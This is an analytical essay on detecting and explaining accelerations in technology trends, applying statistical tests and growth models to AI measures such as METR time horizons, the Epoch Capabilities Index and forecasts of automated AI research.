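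Forecasts based on average yearly changes give little information about rare, abrupt events. Grace (2020) reported on a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in about 38 trends, including ship size, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten jumps clearly equaled more than a century of progress.

Grace also looked briefly at growth rates and found a fairly sharp change in 15 of the trends. In 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. She suggested that a jump might signal more fast progress, but warned against relying on this without checking it.

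In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed, a jump occurred at the same time. This does not mean that faster growth follows most jumps. The trends averaged more than two jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, so many jumps may have had no lasting effect on growth.

Individual cases turned out very differently:

- **Light intensity.** The brightest artificial light sources had improved by about 0.5% a year. After a jump in 1943, they improved by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. That is a doubling every 13 months.
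- **Superconductors.** These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. Between 1986 and 1988, the highest temperature at which one worked rose from about 30 kelvin to 125. It continued to rise afterwards.
- **Building height.** The tallest structure rose from 13 meters to 146.5 in about a century of Egyptian pyramid building. No one then built a taller one for nearly four thousand years.

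Ship size is the closest parallel to a hyperbolic forecast. The size of the British navy's largest warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. By many measures, no one built a larger one for about forty years.

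The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic curve. The curve an analyst assumes beforehand can affect whether a new record counts as a jump, and therefore whether growth seems to have changed abruptly.

### How often chance looks like acceleration

Suppose that a technology's true growth rate never changes, but that its yearly growth varies randomly around that rate with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent years has a variance of σ²/n. An analyst who compares n₁ earlier years with n₂ recent ones adds the two variances, so the standard error of the difference is

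σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard error depends mostly on the shorter window. With three recent years, it cannot fall below σ/√3, or about 0.58σ, however long the earlier record is.

Hard disks in Farmer and Lafond's data improved by an average of 0.58 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, which is a doubling every 14 months in storage per dollar. With their K of 0.32 as σ, a comparison of 15 earlier years with 3 recent ones has a standard error of

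0.32 × √(1/15 + 1/3) = 0.20.

Even if the true growth rate had not changed, the measured recent rate would exceed the earlier one by at least one standard error about one time in six. The doubling time would then seem to have fallen from 14 months to 10.6 or less. Analysts commonly require a difference of about two standard errors, and chance alone produces an increase that large only about once in 44 times.

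Correlated errors make this threshold too low. If good years tend to follow one another, three good years in a row are less surprising and count as fewer than three separate observations. With the correlation that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecasting errors, the standard error in this example rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

Choosing the break date after seeing the data raises the threshold again. In a long series, the difference at the most striking date must be about three standard errors to be as convincing as a difference of two at a date chosen in advance.

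| Assumptions for the hard disk example | Recent doubling time needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|
| Independent years, date chosen in advance | 8.4 months or less |
| Correlated years, date chosen in advance | 7.6 months or less |
| Correlated years, date chosen after seeing the data | 6.2 months or less |

The same calculation gives a rough check on the time horizon of AI agents. If its doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, its yearly growth rose by 1.19 on the logarithmic scale. With five years of data before the change and two after it, that increase is more than two standard errors if σ is below 0.71. This assumes that growth in each year is independent and that the analyst chose the date of the change in advance. If the analyst chose the date afterwards, σ has to be below 0.47. The increase would pass both tests if σ were the same as for hard disks, but neither if it were the same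 as for DNA sequencing. Seven years of data are too few to measure σ well for the time horizon.

A large σ can reflect a sudden change in the trend rather than random progress. The value of 0.83 for DNA sequencing comes from NHGRI's cost series, which includes the sudden fall after 2007. Using this value to compare the six years before October 2007 with the four years after gives a standard error of 0.54. The yearly rates differed by 1.28, or 2.4 standard errors. One of the largest accelerations on record would therefore pass the ordinary test but fail the test for a date chosen after seeing the data.

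When a data series is short, evidence about why growth sped up can be more convincing than a statistical test. For example, the sequencing centers switched to a new method at a known time, so an analyst could have chosen the date when the trend changed without looking at the costs.

### Which technologies researchers study

A list of famous accelerations can't show how often trends accelerate, because it leaves out the trends that didn't. People remember DNA sequencing and fiber capacity partly because they improved so quickly, while few remember technologies whose growth rate stayed the same. Ten accelerations would be 20% of 50 trends but only 1% of 1,000.

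The larger studies have selection problems of their own. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so Grace treated the share of trends with large jumps, 32%, as an upper limit for technology in general. The 2013 team used whatever data they could find, as did Farmer and Lafond. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies without a clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They got similar results when they discarded half of the remaining technologies at random. This shows that their findings did not depend on a few unusual cases, but it does not correct for technologies that no one measured.

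Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, noted that researchers had reliable measurements for only a little over 30 fields, which accounted for less than 15% of US patents. Software and clinical medicine, two large fields, had hardly any. Singh and colleagues used patent data to estimate a yearly rate of improvement for each of 1,757 fields. A single rate per field cannot show whether progress sped up, but the number of fields suggests how many could seem to speed up by chance. If all of them improved at a steady rate, about 40 would still seem to have sped up by two standard errors or more in any one comparison.

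Selection also affects what seems to happen after an acceleration. A trend singled out for a few unusually fast years has probably had some good luck that is unlikely to last, so its growth will tend to slow afterwards even if the underlying rate never changed. Famous cases are therefore somewhat more likely than cases in a fair sample to seem to return to their old rate. Luck could explain a modest burst of two or three years, but not 17 years of faster growth in processor speed.

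To measure how often trends accelerate, researchers would have to choose the technologies and dates before looking at the growth rates, then count how many sped up and measure how long the faster growth lasted. Farmer and Lafond came closest, because they made forecasts from every possible year in each series instead of selecting interesting years. But they measured forecast errors and did not count how often growth sped up and stayed faster.

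## Theories of why growth speeds up and what ends it

Many things could happen after growth speeds up, but knowing why it sped up can rule some of them out. Four mechanisms can shorten a doubling time, and they end in different ways.

| Mechanism | What happens to the doubling time | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology replaces an old one | It drops suddenly, then lengthens once most users have switched | The average speeds up, but neither technology does on its own |
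| Spending surges | It stays short until budgets can grow no faster than the economy | Performance per dollar keeps improving at its old pace |
| Several S-curves overlap | It lengthens as each curve levels off, unless a new one begins | Some components have stopped improving while the total still grows |
| The technology speeds up its own development | It shrinks with every doubling | The growth rate rises with the level of the technology, whatever the date or budget |

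### Switching to a new technology

Costs can fall quickly when users switch to a better technology, even if no technology is improving faster than before. Suppose two kinds of machine both halve in cost every 24 months, but the new kind is always 16 times cheaper. If all users switch within a year, the switch halves the average cost four times, and ordinary progress adds half a halving. That is 4.5 halvings in 12 months, or one every 2.7 months. After that year, the halving time returns to 24 months.

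Plotting the old and new technologies separately shows the cause, because each line stays straight while their average bends. Genome sequencing fits this pattern only in part, because the new machines also improved unusually fast for their first few years. If the new technology keeps improving faster than the old one did, growth follows a new exponential, as it did when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones in the 1940s.

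Growth can also speed up while a new method takes a rising share of a growing budget. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* explains the recent speed-up in time horizons this way, with reinforcement learning as the new method. If total training compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years, reinforcement learning compute grows 1,250-fold, doubling every 2.3 months. After that, its share can at most double again, so its growth has to slow to about the rate of total training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months.

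The gain from such a burst lasts after the burst ends. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, which puts them two years ahead of it. One commenter on the post thought the horizons at 80% reliability already showed the burst ending. They had barely risen after GPT-4, climbed fast as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. The horizons at 50% reliability don't show a slowdown so far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that they were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November.

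A backlog of unused ideas can produce a similar burst. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that this explains a recent jump in how well OpenAI's models predict text. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, then applied two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026. It also had enough spare computing power to make its training runs larger soon afterwards. gw does not claim to have proved this but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If a backlog is the cause, the fast stretch should follow an unusually slow one, and the average over both should be close to the old rate.

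### Spending that outgrows the economy

Total computing power is spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so

doublings of compute per year = doublings of spending per year + doublings of price-performance per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 1.8 doublings of compute a year. Better chips add another 0.6, so compute doubles every five months. If spending could grow only as fast as the world economy, at about 3% a year, compute would double every 19 months.

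World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The time for a training run's cost to grow from $1 billion to that amount, at 3.5-fold a year, is

ln(120 trillion / 1 billion) / ln 3.5 = ln 120,000 / ln 3.5 ≈ 9.3 years.

Allowing for 3% yearly growth in the economy adds only about three months. The limit would come much earlier in practice, since no one can spend the whole world's output on a training run. Costs would reach 1% of world output in 5.7 years. Because costs grow tenfold every 1.8 years, a tenfold error in the starting cost would shift this estimate by only 1.8 years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly projects that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

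The slowdown might come with little warning. If spending follows an S-curve, its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling it has reached. Spending that once grew 3.5-fold a year would still be growing 3.1-fold a year at a tenth of the ceiling, but only 1.9-fold a year at half the ceiling, less than two years later.

Better software would soften the effect on AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that over the past decade investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.5-fold. It also estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen threefold a year. Multiplying the three gives 11-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", a doubling every 3.4 months. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still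 double effective compute every 5.5 months, provided that software kept improving at the same pace without ever-larger computers to test it on.

A spending surge is the easiest of the four mechanisms to recognize, because an analyst can divide the measure by spending. If the acceleration disappears, spending caused it. But the test can miss part of the effect, because under Wright's law a surge in orders also makes performance per dollar improve faster while it lasts.

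### Overlapping S-curves

An exponential trend can be the combined result of several technologies that each follow an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about the case in which the technologies multiply one another's effects. Their total is the product of k S-curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function. The curves are identical except that their turning points come at α, 2α and so on, with α at least 2 so that they are well separated. Each curve grows like e^x long before its turning point and is almost flat long after it.

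The theorem divides the history of the product into three stages. Up to time zero, all k curves are growing, so the product grows like e^(kx), a steady exponential. Between the first turning point and the last, it approximately follows

exp(−(α / 2) × (k − x / α)²).

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, so it falls by 1 each time another curve levels off. After the last turning point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. If there are four curves and the doubling time starts at 6 months, the later doubling times would be roughly 8, 12 and 24 months, followed by a plateau.

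In the theorem, growth only slows, because all the curves are already growing at full speed at the start. An acceleration requires a component that has little effect at first. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI agents has one:

time horizon = base ability × (1 + γ × reasoning ability)

Both abilities follow S-curves, and γ sets how much reasoning can add. (The formula omits a constant that converts the result into minutes.) While reasoning ability is close to zero, the bracket stays near 1 and contributes no growth. It then rises quickly and levels off at 1 + γ. If γ is 99, reasoning eventually multiplies the horizon by 100, and growth is fastest when that multiplier reaches 10. At that point the doubling time stops shrinking, although half the gain on a logarithmic scale is still to come.

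Ge and colleagues fitted both a single S-curve and this two-part model to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The single curve reached its turning point on June 6, 2025. In the two-part model, base ability reached its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then flattened.

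The single S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential when measured by average squared error (27 against 340). But this measure uses errors in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm, so a few recent models dominate it. An estimate for GPT-5 that is 10% too low misses by 14 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. An estimate of one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, is 30 times too high but adds less than 1. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

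A logistic S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, so later horizons can test whether the turning point came in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months after that, and METR put its horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If GPT-5 was on the curve, horizons should never have exceeded about four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but cautioned against taking that figure literally because METR had few very long tasks. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, or a work week, according to Faisal. METR's larger task suites also raised some of the older estimates, but not by enough to explain a horizon nine times the predicted limit.

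The two-part model has probably failed as well. If the horizon had doubled every seven months since GPT-5, it would be just under 7 hours in early July 2026. Reasoning ability would have passed its turning point by then, so it could at most roughly double that horizon, to around 13 hours. A work week is three times as long. Estimates at this length are still uncertain, although METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours concerned its older tasks, and the new suite includes much longer ones.

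These results count against the two fitted curves more than against the general idea. Supporters of the theory can explain any continued growth after the fact by adding another S-curve, such as one for a new training method. Ge and colleagues say that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to name the components in advance and measure each one separately, for example by testing new models with reasoning switched off. Signs that some components had stopped improving would then be a warning, even while the overall trend continued.

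### Technology that speeds up its own development

The growth rate can also depend on the technology's own level, x:

dx/dt = k × x^(1 + ε)

If ε is zero, this is exponential growth at the constant rate k. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as x rises. Integrating from x to 2x gives the time for one doubling:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (k × ε × x^ε)

The next doubling starts from 2x instead of x, which multiplies the denominator by 2^ε. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months.

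World population once grew roughly this way, with ε close to 1. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern for machines that design faster machines. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years.

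The equation can also be tested by plotting the growth rate, k × x^ε, against x on logarithmic axes, which should give a straight line with slope ε. A spending surge or a switch of technology wouldn't necessarily produce such a line, because the growth rate would then depend on budgets or on the date of the switch. But x has to double several times before the line can be distinguished from random variation.

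#### Diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as the easiest discoveries run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simplified example of how this can cancel the feedback. An AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though more systems are at work. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Growth is exactly exponential if the number of papers needed doubles each time.

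Forethought, a research organization, summarizes this balance as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. The ε in the feedback equation equals 1 − 1/r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 month |
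| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 5 days |

For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's overall guess was 1 to 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing, because past software progress happened while researchers had more and more computers to experiment on. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes 29% less time.

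Software could improve rapidly for a year even if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, and progress would then slow further.

#### A minimum time for each improvement

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to build, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite span. Halving the generation time each round is fast enough, but having later rounds take a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first round's time is too slow, because those times add up without limit.

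There is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement can take. Designing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An AI system can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Once the generation time stops shrinking, the size of each improvement determines how growth continues. If every round takes a month and makes AI 50% better, growth is exponential with a doubling time of 1.7 months. If every round adds the same fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If the percentage gain keeps rising, say from 10% to 20% to 30% a month, growth remains superexponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord considers the exponential case quite plausible, with growth slowing again as AI nears some upper limit.

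The time horizon could also accelerate without any feedback, because of how it measures ability. An agent might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If engineers lower that chance in equal steps from 4% to 3%, 2% and 1%, the length of task the agent can finish half the time rises from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69. One more step, to 0%, would make the time horizon infinite, but that would mean only that the agent had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Evidence of feedback therefore has to come from the research process, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI developers to report their generation times.

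### Whether the precedents apply to AI research

People did the research behind almost all earlier accelerations. Engineers used computers to design chips, but the number of engineers still limited the work. Under those conditions, growth can be steady even when returns to research are very strong. A previous report by Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's analysis, put r for computing hardware at about 7. If the total amount of research doubled every ten years, hardware performance per dollar would then double every 17 months. But if the hardware did the research, with the same r, each doubling would take only 0.55 times as long as the last. The long exponential trends of the past are therefore weak evidence about what happens once AI does AI research.

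AI labor could also grow far faster than a human workforce. In early 2025 Forethought estimated that the computers used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But if a system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thinking, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, though better software would soon raise that number.

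The loop may already have started. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The main reply is that AI research needs large computers as well as researchers, because new ideas have to be tested on them. The supply of those computers depends on factories, power plants and budgets. Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on the benefit of extra processor cores, applies here too. If researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, unlimited AI labor makes the project at most 3.3 times as fast. A twofold speed-up shows only that such waiting took up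 no more than half of the original project time.

Forethought answers that experiments would need less compute as software improved, so researchers could run more of them on the same computers. Small experiments can also often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But some algorithms may work only at large scales, in which case neither small experiments nor more AI researchers could replace larger computers.

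Training time is a separate obstacle, since the largest runs last for months. Forethought expects developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. Training times could then keep falling, so they would delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. Ord objects that every stage probably has some minimum length, and one slow stage is enough to stop the generation time from shrinking.

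Benchmarks may also overstate how much research AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The feedback equation depends on how useful AI is for research, so benchmark scores can rise quickly even when the feedback is weak.

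The precedents are more useful for judging these bottlenecks than for judging the strength of the feedback. Heat would have limited clock speeds, and unstable magnetic grains would have limited disk density, no matter who did the research. AI researchers might have found the next design sooner, but they would still have needed time to build and test it. Software is less tied to such physical limits, and Forethought sees no reason to think the ceiling lies just above human ability.

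In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power keeps extra AI labor from making much difference, since compute had not begun to grow any faster. It does not rule out shortages that take effect later. He now considers an accelerating loop more likely than before but far from inevitable. Even without such a loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which would be a new exponential trend if the faster pace held.

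## AI measures that sped up after 2023, from benchmarks and market trackers

Several measures of AI have grown faster since 2023, and one has already slowed again. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, doubling every 4.6 months. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If the 2023 pace had continued, chipmakers would now be selling about twelve times as much computing power each quarter as they do.

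The surge in chip sales came after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, so almost all of the growth in 2023 must have come from higher spending. Sales did not keep accelerating, but without a growth rate for the years before 2023, we cannot tell whether they returned to their old pace or settled into a new exponential trend.

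Performance per dollar began improving faster only after growth in chip sales had slowed, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These gains come in spurts with each new chip generation, so another flat stretch may follow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track AI abilities for long. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test, and most tests soon become too easy to separate the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that

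expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own slope a. Some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one, which lets the researchers place the two on the same scale.

The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on this index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

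The index rises in a straight line, but it has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. At 14 points a year, doubling Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 260 would take 9.3 years. If 100 were subtracted from every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty, the formula would predict the same benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have a score of 30, and doubling it would take only 2.1 years.

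In the index's formula, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in those odds. When the index speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, the odds double in 43% of the time they took before. For example, a seven-month doubling time would become three months. This holds only if the formula is right across the whole scale, which is hard to check because the easy and hard benchmarks test different skills.

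### METR's successive estimates

METR's time horizon has a doubling time because it is a length of time, with a true zero. In January 2026, METR published estimates from its second task suite alongside those from its first. Brackets show confidence intervals.

| First year included | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
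| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the first suite, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so growth might not have sped up at all. The interval on the second suite excludes that figure. METR had also moved its tests to new software, but this explains little of the difference, because three models run on the second suite had nearly the same time horizons with the old and new software.

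In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Across the second suite and the new one, time horizons doubled every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is slower than the 89 days measured in January, although the tasks are different. The newest data don't show that the doubling time is still shrinking.

The periods in METR's table overlap. Comparing individual models gives rougher rates, but for separate periods.

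| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 7.3 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 27 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 2.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.1 months or less |

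Time horizons barely grew for 14 months after GPT-4, then grew twelvefold in nine months. Across both periods, they doubled every 5.7 months on average, only a little faster than before 2023. A trend fitted from 2024 starts near the end of the slow stretch, so its doubling time of 89 days partly reflects catching up with the earlier trend.

The pace since early 2025 is better evidence of a lasting change. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, time horizons grew 40-fold in at most 21 months, doubling every 3.9 months or faster. The individual figures are uncertain. If Opus 4.5's horizon were at either end of METR's confidence interval, the 3.7-month doubling time in the table would become 2.5 or 6.0 months, but even 6.0 months would be shorter than the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

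### Tests of the shape of the curve

In March 2025, METR compared three curves and favored an exponential over a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. Epoch AI ran a broader test in April 2026, fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. Five of the eight curves speed up continuously, and one of those five reaches infinity at a finite date.

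The researchers compared how accurately the curves forecast. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. This method penalizes a curve that bends to fit past data but then overshoots.

On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, a straight line on the logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so this result supports a single switch to faster exponential growth more than a continually shrinking doubling time. However, several of the continuously accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, and the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

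The speed-up also has possible causes other than reasoning. Over the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. On WeirdML V2, where a steady trend fitted the data best, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

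A trend's shape also depends on the metric. Halving an agent's chance of error at each step of a task roughly doubles its time horizon, and error rates typically fall as a power of training compute. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, steady exponential growth in compute therefore produces steady exponential growth in horizons.

This account can explain the recent acceleration only if something else also changed, because training compute has kept doubling about every 5.2 months since 2020. Each doubling of compute has to cut errors by about 40% for horizons to double every seven months, and by about 63% for them to double every 3.6 months. Developers must therefore have got more out of each unit of training compute, or added something that the training figures do not fully capture, such as longer reasoning when the models are used.

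### Errors that could bend the trend

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that, among METR tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. This explains part of the speed-up on METR's tasks. On data they had not used to fit it, their method predicted successes better than METR's, which assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

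In the table of individual models, the fastest period, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covers most of this flat range, so some of that twelvefold gain probably required only a small improvement in ability. But the flat range makes the preceding slow period more puzzling, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both inside the range, where gains should have been easy. The doublings since February 2025 are all above the range. Fithian and Nguyen did not dispute the exponential growth itself.

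The human times are another source of error. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. But these corrections barely changed the doubling time, because most of them affected old and new models alike.

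Errors that grow with task length are more serious. In March 2026 METR corrected one such error, a penalty in its software that made each model's predicted success fall too slowly as tasks got longer. This overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed 50% of the time and understated it for weak models, making the trend too steep. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling and would add a few days to the January figure of 89 days.

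Other choices have larger effects on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, at about 12 hours. METR listed the main ones:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' time horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve for success against task length | up to 35% shorter |
| Only tasks that METR has never published | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, within about 10% for most others |
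| Allowing for errors in the human times | about 30% shorter, possibly 0% to 60% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter |

With the standard curve, a model's estimated horizon can fall when it passes more tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve would drop more steeply and reach 50% success at a shorter task length.

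METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the longest estimates are especially likely to be too high. Models that can do those tasks therefore get time horizons that are too long. This error grows as the best models approach the longest tasks in the suite, which makes progress seem to speed up.

Even the largest of these corrections would not remove the acceleration. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 3.2 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 60% shorter than measured, the doubling time would be 5.0 months. Several errors could add up, but the new suite has much longer tasks, which should reduce these errors, and it gave a similar doubling time.

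### Benchmark tasks and real work

A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, which isn't true of much real work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

The November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where software can check answers, so these results would be expected if reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration. They do not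 show whether models' judgment is improving slowly or just started from a lower level.

Naam made the most direct comparison with real work, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, 2026, he put the benchmark-based horizon at 80% reliability at 26.7 hours. The central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. When the same models are used on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

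If the horizon on real work stayed at 1/33 of the benchmark horizon, it would grow at the same rate, about 18 months behind at the current pace. The slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October is therefore the best evidence that the acceleration may not extend to real research. But that evidence covers only four months, in which the benchmark horizon would have doubled once.

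The comparison has other weaknesses. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations from the ECI, not METR measurements. Some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks had no solution, an agent would have to finish 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate, which would make its horizon look much shorter. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and its models may be ahead of the other companies' on such work.

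### Forecasts made during the acceleration

Forecasters who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking have so far overestimated benchmark progress. The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures group, in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its superexponential curve predicted an 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and a commenter called this strong evidence against the curve. Two months after the deadline, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

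In autumn 2026 the scenario was still ahead of the benchmarks, but by less than that early miss might suggest. Naam calculated that the scenario's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's, which made them about three times as long as the benchmark-based horizons for the same models. With benchmark horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that gap amounted to five or six months of progress.

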